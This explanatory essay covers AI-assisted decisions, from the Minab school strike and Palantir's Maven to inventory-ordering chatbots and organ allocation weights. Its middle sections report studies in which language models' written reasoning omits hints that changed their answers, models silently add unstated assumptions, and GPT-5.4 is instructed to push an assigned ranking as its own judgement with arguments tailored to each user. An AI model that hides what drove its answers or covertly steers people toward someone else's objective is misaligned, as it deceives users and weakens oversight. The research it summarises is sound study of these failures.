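On 28 February 2026, two American missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The US military was using Palantir's Maven system, which combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff choose and prioritise targets. How far AI contributed to the strike remains in dispute.

The fullest account comes from officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation, who spoke anonymously for the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). They described several failures:

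- **Outdated intelligence.** The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and the main database still classified it as a military site. Satellite images showed separate walls and entrances by 2017.
- **A missed warning.** An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database.
- **Speed.** The US hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Preparing target lists had taken staff hours in earlier conflicts, but much of that work now took minutes with Maven.
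- **Fewer reviewers.** The Pentagon had cut the command's civilian-protection team from ten people to one, and nobody from such a team reviewed the site.
- **Reliance on Maven.** Some staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence.

Palantir denies responsibility for the Minab school strike, saying that identifying deficiencies in the intelligence is not its job and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. In Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026), former military officials blame people rather than AI for the stale data behind the strike. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed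 a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

Automation bias could have played a part even if a human made the decision. If staff took the absence of a warning from Maven as a sign that the intelligence was sound, they missed a problem because the system had not flagged it. Palantir regarded data quality as the government's responsibility, so each side may have assumed that the other was checking. A person familiar with the matter told the newspaper that Palantir has since enabled Maven to re-examine intelligence and flag inconsistencies.

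The case is weaker evidence for deskilling. At least one analyst had the skill to notice the change, and the military had removed most of the civilian-protection staff rather than let their abilities fade. It's also unclear whether a civilian-protection review would have caught the mistake. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed a war crime. The US has not publicly accepted responsibility. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported in October that the Pentagon planned to withhold its findings until after the November elections. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reported that they were still unpublished on 26 November. Until they are published, outsiders can't tell whether the investigators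 blame junior staff for a process that their superiors had rushed.

More explanation from Maven might not have helped. According to Military Times, its language model drafted legal justifications for strikes. A justification based on the old classification would have repeated the mistake in persuasive language. The date someone last verified the building's use would have been more useful, provided a reviewer had time to read it and the authority to remove the target.

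### Is opacity the cause?

Much of this evidence suggests that people stop checking even when nothing is hidden. Anyone can work out the price of the ball, and a doctor can see the growth inside the box the software draws. Automation bias and loss of skill can therefore occur without opacity.

In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, with 485 people, a 30-second limit per question lowered unaided accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. The limit did not reliably change how often people followed wrong advice, which was 72% with it and 75% without. But across all three experiments, people under time pressure both rejected wrong advice and found the right answer only 6% of the time, about 12 percentage points less often than people without it. An operator in a hurry may sense that a plan is wrong but not have time to find a better one.

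Incentives can discourage even diligent managers from checking a system's orders. Suppose it costs the clinic $2 of staff time to check an order, a check catches 60% of mistakes, and a missed mistake costs $150. Checking is worthwhile only if more than about 2.2% of orders contain mistakes. If the system improves and the mistake rate falls to 1%, the manager has good reason to stop checking. But if new data later raise the rate to 5%, she may not find out, because she is no longer checking.

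The HBS AI Institute describes an experiment in which Dell'Acqua gave recruiters AI of differing quality. Those who received better AI spent less effort on job applications and assessed them less accurately than those who received worse AI. To counter this, a company can reserve time for checks and reward people for finding errors.

Opacity also makes some mistakes impossible to find. Suppose somebody enters $3 instead of $8 as the clinic's cost of a missing unit. The system will recommend about 105 units instead of 117, the risk of running out will double to 40%, and the expected cost will rise by $11 a week. An order of 105 looks reasonable next to average demand of 100, so even a careful manager with plenty of time would probably approve it. If the panel shows the $3, she can spot the mistake in seconds because she knows what a courier costs, though whether she checks will depend on her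 time and incentives.

### Explanations that increase overreliance

Explaining an AI's recommendations can also make people less careful. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested explanations of AI answers on tasks that included judging the tone of reviews and answering law-school admission questions. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. People may take an explanation as a sign of competence without examining its content.

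The effect of an explanation depends on whether it makes checking easier. Spatola cites a Stanford analysis that found explanations reduce overreliance only under certain conditions, especially when using the explanation takes less effort than doing the task alone and people have a reason to look for errors. This fits the robot-route experiment by Sukkerd and colleagues, in which people could check the explanations with simple arithmetic and made better judgements. The nurse manager could not do a similar check on a paragraph of fluent reasons for ordering 105 units.

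### Asking for a judgement first

Another approach is to make people think before they see the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of doing this with 199 people who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals. In one design, people made their own choice before seeing the AI's. In another they had to wait for the advice, and in the third they saw it only if they requested it. Taken together, these designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation straight away. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and the benefits were greater for people who enjoy demanding mental work.

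Judging first can also make people stick to their own answer. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI help. Those who recorded a provisional judgement before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with it. The extra step did not slow them down. In the Cologne forecasting experiments, people also made their own forecast first, which may partly explain why they gave good advice too little weight.

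Requiring a judgement first for every decision would therefore waste some good advice and annoy busy staff. The clinic could instead ask the nurse manager for her own order one week in six, then show her the recommendation and let her choose either. This would take a few minutes, give her about nine practice decisions a year and leave a record of her unaided judgement. If her orders drifted further from the best order for the demand she expected, the hospital would have an early sign that she was losing the skill to question the system.

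## Can an AI model's own account of its trade-offs be trusted?

A nurse manager who wants to question a recommendation will usually start with the reasons given for it. Suppose a chatbot tells her to order 105 units because that balances the risk of running out against the cost of waste. This plausible explanation doesn't show whether the clinic's costs of $8 per unit short and $2 per unit wasted affected the answer. With those costs and the usual forecast, the best order is 117 units.

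A faithful explanation reports what produced the recommendation. If a solver produced it, anyone who has the objective can check the explanation with arithmetic. The delivery company's planner can add $1,500 for each percentage point of lateness to the cost of each plan and confirm that plan A has the lowest total. The weight may be wrong, and the objective may leave out night shifts, but the planner still knows why the solver recommended plan A.

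A large language model generates both its recommendation and its reasons as text, and nothing in that process guarantees that the reasons describe what influenced the recommendation. The model also has no stated objective that a planner could recompute to check them. In systems such as ParetoChat, where a language model chooses the weights and a solver finds the plan, a planner can recompute only the solver's part.

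### Changing one input

Researchers can't read a model's real reasons directly, so they change something in the input and look at what happens. The most common version uses hints:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint added, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C.
3. If the answer switches to C, conclude that the hint influenced it.
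4. Check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers led by Chen tested whether two models that write out their reasoning before answering mention a hint that led them to switch answers. The faithfulness rate, the share of switched answers for which the reasoning mentions the hint, was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 reasoning models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The faithfulness rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so small differences between models mean little, but the gap between the best and worst models is far larger.

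Across all 12 models, the reasoning mentioned the user's suggestion in only 53.9% of the cases where that suggestion had changed the answer. If a manager asking a chatbot for advice says she was considering 140 units, she may get a recommendation close to 140, with reasons that never mention her remark. She could easily mistake that recommendation for independent support.

The final answer an operator sees may also be less faithful than the reasoning the model writes first. Using a keyword search, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the models' preliminary reasoning but only about 28.6% of their final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which studies this gap, distinguishes faithfulness from the mere appearance of words related to the hint. A keyword search cannot show whether the text credits the hint with changing the answer, and a short answer naturally leaves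 things out. Even so, a planner who reads only the final answer would often miss an influence that the preliminary reasoning mentions.

In another test, researchers ask the model for a counterfactual explanation of its answer. The model edits the input in a way it predicts will change the answer, and the researchers then run the edited version. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that the success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. In the hint test, by contrast, the model's family and training predicted faithfulness better than its size did. The two tests measure different abilities, since a model may correctly predict that an edit will change its answer without having reported what led to the original one.

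### Explanations of ordinary behaviour

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) looked for unexpected behaviour in responses to real users' prompts, because hints are artificial. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B described a short piece of code that picks a random number. It gave the range as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11, and it made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 attempts. When an investigating AI agent renamed the code's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30 attempts. The original names had misled the model, although they did not affect the calculation.

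The researchers also tested whether tools that read a model's internal activity help predict such results. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked it to estimate whether the edit would change the other model's behaviour. None of the three tools improved its predictions. Their outputs often described both the feature that the edit changed and the resulting behaviour, but seldom linked them. One tool's outputs explicitly linked cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect.

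Training can improve a model's account of itself, but good results on tests with hints may not carry over to other questions. Karvonen and colleagues cite a method that raised performance by 35 percentage points with hints but only two on more general questions. They trained models on a wider range of behaviour to answer yes or no when asked if an edit would change what they did, and the improvement carried over better, including to hints. Training models to write full explanations, which is closer to what a planner needs, gave mixed results.

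### Orders that hardly respond to costs

The newsvendor problem offers a stricter test, because the best order is known and depends on the costs. Liu and colleagues gave three language models the same wodgets game that Schweitzer and Cachon had given to students. Without the formula for the best order, the models' average orders at the two wodget costs were:

| Who ordered | Cost of 3 francs | Cost of 9 francs | Change |
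|---|---|---|---|
| Best order | 225 | 75 | −150 |
| Students | 177 | 134 | −43 |
| GPT-4 | 182 | 175 | −7 |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 169 | −7 |
| LLaMA-8B | 148 | 158 | +11 |

The models' explanations nevertheless discussed the trade-off at length, and "balance" was one of their most common words. In one round with the expensive wodgets, GPT-4o ordered 230 units to "balance profit maximization with inventory risk minimization". That order would lose about 360 francs on average, while the best order would earn about 114.

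The explanations also tended to stress the less expensive mistake. They emphasised avoiding leftover stock when wodgets were cheap and a missed sale would lose more money than a leftover wodget, and they emphasised lost sales when wodgets were expensive. Some models calculated the best quantity correctly and then ordered a different amount, so a correct formula in an explanation doesn't prove that the order follows from it. When given the formula, GPT-4o ordered close to the best quantity, but GPT-4's orders sometimes moved further from it in later rounds.

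Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *AIM-Bench*, measured the same pull towards average demand with an anchoring factor, α:

order = average demand + (1 − α) × (best order − average demand).

An α of 0 means the model places the best order, and an α of 1 means it orders the average demand whatever the costs. In the test with cheap stock, GPT-4o scored 1 and 0.925 under two wordings of the task, and GPT-4.1 scored 0.405. DeepSeek-V3 scored 1.375, so its order was even further from the best one than average demand was. At the clinic, where the best order is 117, the same biases would lead GPT-4o to order about 100 or 101, GPT-4.1 about 110 and DeepSeek-V3 about 94. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite showed no such bias, but in a game where each firm in a supply chain orders from the next, it exaggerated swings in demand more than the other four models did.

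A prompt that encouraged more careful reflection lowered Qwen-2.5-72B's α from 0.70 to 0.255 under one wording and from 0.74 to 0.245 under the other. That is a large improvement from a change of prompt, but about a third of the original bias remained. All these models are now old, and newer ones may do much better, but the more recent Gemini 3 Flash responded weakly to shortage costs in Baek and colleagues' inventory tests.

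Repeating a question is a poor way to detect such a bias. In *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025) ran GPT-4o and two Claude Sonnet models three times in each version of an auction game and a newsvendor game. The models' decisions in repeated runs had correlations above 0.99. A model can therefore give the same bad order every time, which a manager might take as a sign of reliability. Instructions to seek or avoid risk predictably shifted the models' behaviour. A software company could set the clinic's level of risk through such an instruction without the manager seeing it.

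### Business rules that nobody stated

A language model that turns a planner's request into an optimisation problem often has to fill gaps. Suppose a dispatcher asks for the shortest courier routes but doesn't say whether couriers must return to the depot. If the model adds that requirement, every route can change. The solver's figures will be correct for the problem it was given, but the explanation may present the return trip as part of the dispatcher's request.

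Ge, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Before You Optimize*, call this a silent assumption and built a benchmark, OR-Clarify, to measure it. They took 100 complete planning problems and hid 178 facts about objectives, constraints and business rules. They left out gaps that the visible information already resolved. A limit of 15,000 production hours is clearly a maximum, for instance, but demand for 1,000 units doesn't reveal whether late delivery is acceptable. The tested model could question a simulated user, who answered only what it asked, and then had to declare itself ready to build the optimisation model. These results are from the version in which the model offered the user a choice of answers:

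| Model | Runs that uncovered every important rule | Silent assumptions per run | Questions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51% | 0.69 | 2.4 |
| GLM-5.1 | 43% | 0.71 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 45% | 0.66 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58% | 0.46 | 2.9 |

Even the best model often missed at least one hidden fact, although the problems had fewer than two on average. Real requests may leave out more. The simulated user always had the facts, but a real dispatcher may give vague answers or not know the rule.

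Models do better when they ask more questions, but users then have more to answer. Ge and colleagues designed a method that keeps a list of unresolved gaps and uses it to choose each question. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, this raised the share of fully successful runs from 51% to 68% and cut silent assumptions from 0.69 to 0.37 per run, but the number of questions rose from 2.4 to 10. When the model used the same method with open questions instead, it asked only about five but stopped too early in 41% of runs. A dispatcher might accept ten questions when setting up a planning system but not before every route.

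### Advice that serves someone else

The models discussed so far give poor reasons by accident, but a company can also build an assistant to promote its own objective. Suppose the clinic's supplier offers a free ordering assistant, which recommends 133 units, explaining that the clinic has run out twice in the past month and that its older patients find it hard to come back. Both statements may be true, but the order would raise the clinic's expected cost from $56 to $70 a week, and the supplier would sell 16 more units.

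*Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) tested how much this kind of tailoring can influence people. The researchers chose three real pharmaceutical stocks that could defensibly be ranked in any order, and anonymised them. They asked 240 people with investment experience to rank the stocks, discuss them with an AI and rank them again. The AI, GPT-5.4, had been assigned a ranking to promote and told to present it as its own judgement. For half the participants, it connected its arguments to their values and to circumstances such as their job, income and household, but the evidence about the stocks was the same for everyone.

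With the tailored arguments, 59.2% of people changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% without them, and they moved further towards the ranking the AI was promoting. Yet their ratings of the AI's trustworthiness, intelligence and correctness did not detectably change, so a company that relied on satisfaction surveys would miss the effect. People noticed that the AI was using information about them and reported feeling more influenced, but this didn't stop them from changing their rankings.

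Rahman and colleagues propose that the interface should always show which outcome the AI is promoting and whose objective that outcome serves. It should also show which personal details the AI used and how they changed its arguments. The clinic's manager would then see that the assistant belongs to a supplier that earns more from larger orders.

The researchers did not test this proposal, and their results give some reason to doubt it, since people who recognised the tailoring still followed it. They also cite experiments in which messages labelled as AI-generated or personalised still influenced people. The disclosure would probably help more if it came with an independent calculation, such as the shortage cost of about $38 a unit that an order of 133 implies.

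The stock rankings were hypothetical and had no correct answer, so the experiment shows that tailored arguments change decisions but can't show whether those decisions get worse. A planner who knows the products well may also be harder to sway, since in an exploratory analysis, people with less investment experience felt more influenced by the AI.

### The right order for the wrong reason

A recommendation can also be correct while its stated reason is wrong. Suppose two chatbots both recommend 117 units. One weighs the cost of a shortage against the cost of waste, and the other always adds 17 units to average demand. Their recommendations are identical until the cost of a missing unit doubles to $16. The first chatbot then recommends 124, and the second still recommends 117. A manager could not have predicted this difference from their past recommendations alone.

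Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, studied whether people care about this difference. They used a questionnaire to measure the values of 121 people, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's birthday or prepare for a presentation. Three AI advisers responded to each one, and participants chose the adviser they would want to ask:

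| Adviser | Share of choices |
|---|---|
| Decision and reasons both matched the person's values | 31% |
| Decision matched, reasons did not | 29% |
| Reasons matched, decision did not | 40% |

When an adviser's decision matched the person's, giving the wrong reasons made no detectable difference to the adviser's popularity. The most popular adviser recommended the opposite decision but justified it with values the person held. Park and colleagues suggest that people may have wanted another point of view. The result also fits the supplier example, since it suggests that an adviser can appeal to people while arguing against the decision their values favour.

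That preference for shared reasons disappeared when participants chose advisers for new tasks. They were also more reluctant to use AI at all when it would have more control, declining every adviser in 12% of choices about whom to consult and 38% of choices about whom to let act for them.

The study concerned personal dilemmas, and the researchers inferred people's favoured decisions from the questionnaire rather than asking for them. They compared the advisers' stated reasons with people's values, not with what had caused the advice. The study therefore offers little evidence about whether planners can detect an unfaithful explanation, but it suggests that they may not check for one when they like the recommendation.

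### Checks that don't depend on the explanation

The simplest safeguard is to have a solver calculate the order, the costs and the alternatives, and use the language model only to put them into words. Software can then check every number in the text against the solver's output and block any that don't match. This check catches invented figures but can't detect misleading omissions. For example, "Ordering 117 units keeps the expected cost to $56" is accurate, but it leaves out the 19 units that will go to waste. The designer can prevent this by always displaying the main drawback. Errors can also occur before the solver runs, as when ParetoChat misread requests for the smallest possible delay.

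If a language model chooses the order itself, the clinic can test it in the same way as researchers do, by changing one input at a time. A solver provides the correct response to each change:

| Change to the chatbot's input | Best order |
|---|---|
| None | 117 |
| A missing unit costs $2 instead of $8 | 100 |
| A missing unit costs $16 instead of $8 | 124 |
| Demand has a standard deviation of 30 instead of 20 | 125 |
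| The manager mentions that she was considering 140 units | 117 |

If the chatbot recommends 105 units in the first three cases, its paragraph about balancing waste and shortages does not describe how it chose the order. If its recommendation rises in the last case, the manager's remark influenced it, and she can check whether the explanation mentions the remark.

The changes to the inputs need to be large, because raising the cost of a missing unit from $8 to $8.50 should add only one unit to the order, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in the chatbot's answers. Because of this variation, Karvonen and colleagues collected 30 responses to each version of a prompt. Their full investigations cost about $1 to $2 each, so a clinic could afford such a test every month or whenever the supplier updates the chatbot. But the test covers only the inputs that somebody thought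 to change. Passing it shows that the shortage cost affects the chatbot's orders in general, but the chatbot's explanation of this week's order could still be incomplete.

Addressing silent assumptions requires a record made before the recommendation. *ORPilot* (2026) describes a system that interviews the user, asking at most one question at a time, and starts building the optimisation model only when the objective, decisions, constraints and data needs are clear. It updates a written summary after each answer and passes it to the later steps. When Ge and colleagues adapted this interview for their benchmark, silent assumptions fell from 0.68 to 0.27 per run, while the number of questions rose from about three to about five.

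A dated summary also gives later operators a record, which they often lack when developers keep only informal notes. Because the model writes the summary before making a recommendation, it can't adjust the assumptions to suit the result. The summary can still omit a gap that neither the model nor the user noticed, and the model may not follow it afterwards. It should therefore mark which entries the user has confirmed. An entry such as "patients who find no stock will go elsewhere: assumed, not confirmed" would let the nurse manager correct the assumption before the clinic places its order.

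## Who should decide how the objectives are balanced?

A nurse manager corrects a factual assumption when she tells the system that patients will go elsewhere if stock runs out. If she doubles the cost assigned to a missing unit because she hates turning people away, she is changing the clinic's priorities. Software can put both settings on one screen, and one view is that every operator should see and adjust them.

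The rival view is that managers or the public should set the balance once, openly, and operators should apply it consistently. Otherwise, a patient's chance of going without can depend on who places the order. Suppose three clinics in the same hospital group face the same demand, but their managers set the cost of a missing unit at $4, $8 and $16. They will order 109, 117 and 124 units and run out in about 33%, 20% and 12% of weeks.

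A single figure for the whole group can also be wrong for some clinics. A clinic two hours from the nearest courier depot pays more for a shortage, and its manager should be able to say so. She can do this without changing the group's values only if somebody has recorded how much of the $8 is courier fees and how much is a judgement about patients' welfare.

### Where developers set the balance

Developers often work out the balance in meetings with clients, long before an operator sees a recommendation. Lawless and colleagues interviewed 15 optimisation developers, one of whom asks each client how they will measure whether the project has delivered value. Another described clients who want "this to go up or this to go down", a request that leaves out how much of one thing is worth giving up for the other.

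Operators may have little say in how the objectives are balanced. Business leaders, engineers and end users each know part of the problem and sometimes disagree, and one developer had trouble reaching the people with hands-on knowledge of the work. Leaders therefore tend to decide what counts as success, while developers decide which goals to treat as objectives, which to treat as limits, and how to scale them. Operators may get a slider, but it adjusts only the weights that someone chose to expose.

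The developers wanted tools that let them adjust objective weights and quickly see the effect. Lawless and colleagues also recommend a standard record of each model's assumptions and trade-offs, like the "model cards" that describe machine-learning models. Such a record would at least show who chose a weight and why. The interviews covered only developers, so clients and operators might describe these negotiations differently.

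### Donor lungs in the United States

Public bodies have tried to set weights more openly. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which makes US rules for allocating donor organs, introduced "continuous distribution" for lungs in March 2023. Under the old rules, a patient 249 nautical miles from the donor could rank above a much sicker patient at 251. The new system adds up points for each patient and offers the lungs to the one with the highest total.

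*Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021) describes how the network chose the weights. Researchers first used past rankings to estimate the weights implied by the old rules. The network then invited patients, professionals and the public to compare the objectives in pairs. *Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise* (Alcorn, 2020) reports that 196 people took part, spending about eight minutes each. Of these, 44% were transplant hospital professionals and 31% were patients.

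| Part of the score | Implied by the old rules | Public exercise | Adopted in 2023 | Since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency (survival without a transplant) | 7% | 18% | 25% | 23.6% |
| Survival after a transplant | 3% | 19% | 25% | 23.6% |
| Age | 4% | 22% | 20% | 18.9% |
| Biology that makes a match hard to find | 5% | 18% | 15% | 14.2% |
| Having once donated an organ | – | 11% | 5% | 4.7% |
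| Closeness to the donor | 81% | 10% | 10% | 15% |

The first column is for lungs from adult donors, where the old rules put adults ahead of children, while the later columns favour children. The 81% is also less extreme than it looks, because a weight depends on the range it covers, and this one compares a patient at the donor's hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away. Over more realistic distances, closeness still mattered most, but by a much smaller margin.

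The exercise alone could not settle the weights. Transplant hospital professionals were the only group to rank urgency first, while staff who recover organs from donors cared more about efficiency than any other group. The figures in the table count six groups equally, and combining them differently would have given different weights. Alcorn warned the committee that the exercise was not an opinion survey. The committee then simulated ten sets of weights, and researchers at MIT charted how far each goal could improve. They found, for instance, that raising the weight for children above 30% did not benefit children any further. A public dashboard let anyone change parts of the policy and see the effect on sample rankings.

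*Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026), a review, reports that early results under the new score included more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list, though other changes in transplant medicine may have contributed.

However, the organisations that place donor lungs increasingly offered them out of order, in effect overriding the system's ranking. Minutes from OPTN (2025) record that the number of hospitals involved in each ranking had risen by 50%, which makes placing a lung more complicated. In November 2025, the network's Board voted 30 to 2 to raise the weight on closeness from 10% to 15% and reduce the other weights in proportion. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) explains that the change should make the official order easier to follow by shortening distances and putting fewer hospitals near the top of each list.

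According to the minutes of the vote (OPTN, 2025), the network's committee of lung specialists unanimously expressed discomfort with changing the system at that time, partly because out-of-order offers were already falling towards their earlier level. It voted nine to none, with three abstentions, to back the 15% option only if the Board decided that it had to act immediately. In its simulations, weights above 15% were associated with more deaths on the waiting list.

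A weight that goes from 10% to 15% sounds like a modest change, but the Board also replaced the scale that converts distance into points. Under the old formulas, a patient 50 nautical miles from the donor got about 2.7 points more than one 1,000 miles away. Under the new one, the gap is about 11 points. To see what this means for patients, let *d* be the number of days someone would be expected to live in the next year without a transplant. Before the change, the points for urgency were

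25 × (25^(1 − *d*/365) − 1) / 24,

where ^ marks a power. The new formula is the same except that 23.61 replaces the first 25. Suppose the nearer patient has a *d* of 300 and the two are otherwise alike. The distant patient used to rank first with a *d* below about 199 days, but now needs one below about 75.

The network publishes its formulas, so anyone can do this calculation, but the headline percentages don't show the result. Consultation on weights should therefore include examples of pairs of patients whose order would change.

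The Board used an emergency procedure, so the public could comment only after the vote. The change took effect in May 2026 and lapses after 12 months unless the Board adopts it permanently. In comments on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, the directors of a Florida lung programme warned that older patients with scarred lungs, who already lose points for shorter expected survival after a transplant, would now also lose offers from distant donors. Another commenter, Neeraj Sinha, argued that any extra points for closeness should come entirely from the priority for children, which he said would still be overwhelming. The Lung Transplant Foundation's *An Urgent Advocacy Update on Lung Allocation Changes* quotes a professional society's objection that the network had not presented rigorous evidence for either the problem or the remedy.

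The network has promised monthly monitoring and acknowledges that the change will not end out-of-order offers. Minutes from OPTN (2026) show that a web page error had hidden new public comments for about two weeks, and that public figures on out-of-order offers for each organ were still in preparation. Publishing the weights gave critics specific numbers to dispute, but the Board still changed them before consulting, so a balance that is supposed to be set once, openly, also needs an open procedure for changing it.

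### Donor livers in the United Kingdom

Since 2018, the UK has offered many donor livers according to a Transplant Benefit Score. NHSBT (NHS Blood and Transplant), which runs the scheme, defines it as

score = expected survival over five years with this liver − expected survival over five years on the waiting list.

The patient with the highest score gets the first offer. Statistical models estimate both survival figures from age, blood tests and other information, so the weight on age comes from past data and the choice of a five-year limit, rather than from a percentage set by a committee.

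Attia, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK*, examined the consequences using data from a Scottish transplant unit. Standard measures of disease severity were the same in older and younger patients, but the scores were not:

| Median, in days | Aged 60 or over | Aged 25 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,599 | 1,573 |
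| Predicted survival without one | 263 | 861 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 1,317 | 706 |

The limit is five years (1,826 days), so a 30-year-old who might live another 40 years with a new liver gets no credit for the last 35. That limit is a value judgement as well as a technical one. But most of the gap in the table comes from a forecast of survival without a transplant, which Attia and colleagues suggest biases in the waiting-list data may have distorted. Consulting the public about values would not correct any such distortion. Whether the years after the fifth should count is a question of values that better data would not settle.

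The scheme's defenders point to lives saved. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues compared this score in simulations with scores based only on survival before a transplant or only on survival after one, and found that it performed best. In the scheme's first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell and survival after transplants did not worsen. This is a serious defence of the scheme's overall result, but even when there are fewer deaths, they can be unfairly distributed among patients.

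Specialists and patients had some influence on the scheme. NHSBT's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) explains that a Liver Advisory Group agrees the rules and that annual meetings with patient groups have discussed the principles. But in PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025), a group of patient organisations found the weight given to each variable unclear and asked for peer review and a clearer presentation. They had less to work with than the American critics, who knew the weights well enough to argue over five percentage points.

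The US lung score also stops counting survival after five years. Its designers had planned a one-year limit but extended it, partly because people in the public exercise thought one year was too short. Yet American doctors' complaints about age concern older patients, while British critics' concern younger ones. Openness makes the source of a disagreement easier to find, even though it doesn't produce a balance that everyone accepts.

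### Boston's school start times

A Boston school bus serves several schools each morning, so those schools must start at different times. If teenagers start later, which doctors recommend for their sleep, some younger children must start earlier or the city must pay for more buses. *Optimizing schools' start time and bus routes* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) describes software that let officials explore this trade-off. The city wanted later starts for teenagers, fewer late finishes for young children, suitable times for pupils with special needs and lower transport costs.

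The School Committee unanimously approved the plan in December 2017. It would have cut the share of high-school pupils starting before 8 a.m. from 74% to 6%. It would also have changed the hours of most schools, with some young children starting at 7:15 and finishing early in the afternoon. Parents protested that they could not rearrange their jobs or pay for childcare, and the superintendent withdrew the plan within weeks. The project's separate redesign of the bus routes survived and saved about $5 million a year.

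Kade Crockford and Joi Ito argued in the Boston Globe that people should not blame the algorithm for doing what officials had asked. Their point is fair, but it doesn't settle whether officials had asked for the right thing. Families could comment on general goals such as later starts for teenagers, but they learned how those goals would affect their own mornings only when the city published a start time for each school. Optimisation developers face the same problem on a smaller scale when clients object to a proposed plan.

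Boston might have done better to publish three or four complete timetables, with the cost of each and the number of families facing a large change, before approving one. The reform might still have failed, because people who lose a convenient start time notice at once, while the benefits of more sleep are spread across thousands of teenagers.

### Why institutions keep trade-offs out of sight

Showing a trade-off can damage the reputation of the person who made it. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, asked people to judge a hospital administrator. In one version, he had to choose which of two sick boys would receive a liver. In another, he could spend $1 million on saving one boy or on other hospital needs. People thought better of him if he deliberated for a long time over which boy to save, but worse of him if he deliberated for a long time over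 whether to spend the money on a boy, even if he saved the boy.

Tetlock calls the second kind a "taboo trade-off" because it sets something people regard as sacred against money. A clinic that publishes "a missing unit costs $8" risks the same reaction. It could explain that money lost to waste would otherwise pay for other patients' care, so the choice is between patients. This explanation is honest only if the savings go to patient care.

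Fear of liability may also lead a company's lawyers to prefer that nobody writes down how it weighs cost against safety, although its decisions will imply a weight anyway. In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), Viscusi gave mock jurors cases in which a company had decided against a safety improvement. They tended to punish companies more severely for having weighed the cost against the lives at risk.

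Institutions also worry that people will game a published rule. Under the US lung score, a patient who joins the list the day before turning 18 gets 18.89 points that a patient who joins a day later does not get. Sinha's comment calls this a perverse incentive and proposes that the points decline gradually with age. Publishing the rule may invite gaming, but it also allowed an outsider to spot the flaw and suggest a repair. Hiding a formula may not prevent gaming, since the surgeons who had a motive to understate operating times could see the advantage without a published formula.

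The best argument for discretion is that people can often agree on a plan without agreeing on how to weigh the objectives. A committee might unanimously choose delivery plan B while its members disagree about how much a late delivery should count, and forcing them to publish one figure could undo a sensible compromise. Some details, such as the checks that detect false information, also work better if they stay confidential.

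But keeping the weights secret protects bad ones as well as good compromises. People outside the committee can't tell whether the weights reflect careful judgement, an old spreadsheet or one person's convenience. An institution that won't publish its weights can still show them to an independent reviewer, and can publish the plans it rejected and what each would have meant for the people affected. The case for secrecy is weakest where people can't go elsewhere, as with organ allocation and state schools.

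### When neither option is better

Some disagreements may remain even when everyone has the facts. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) calls two options "incommensurable" when neither is better and they are not equally good either. The usual test is to improve one option slightly. If two delivery plans were equally good, cutting the cost of one by $1,000 would make it better, so if a planner still has no preference after the cut, the plans were not equally good to begin with.

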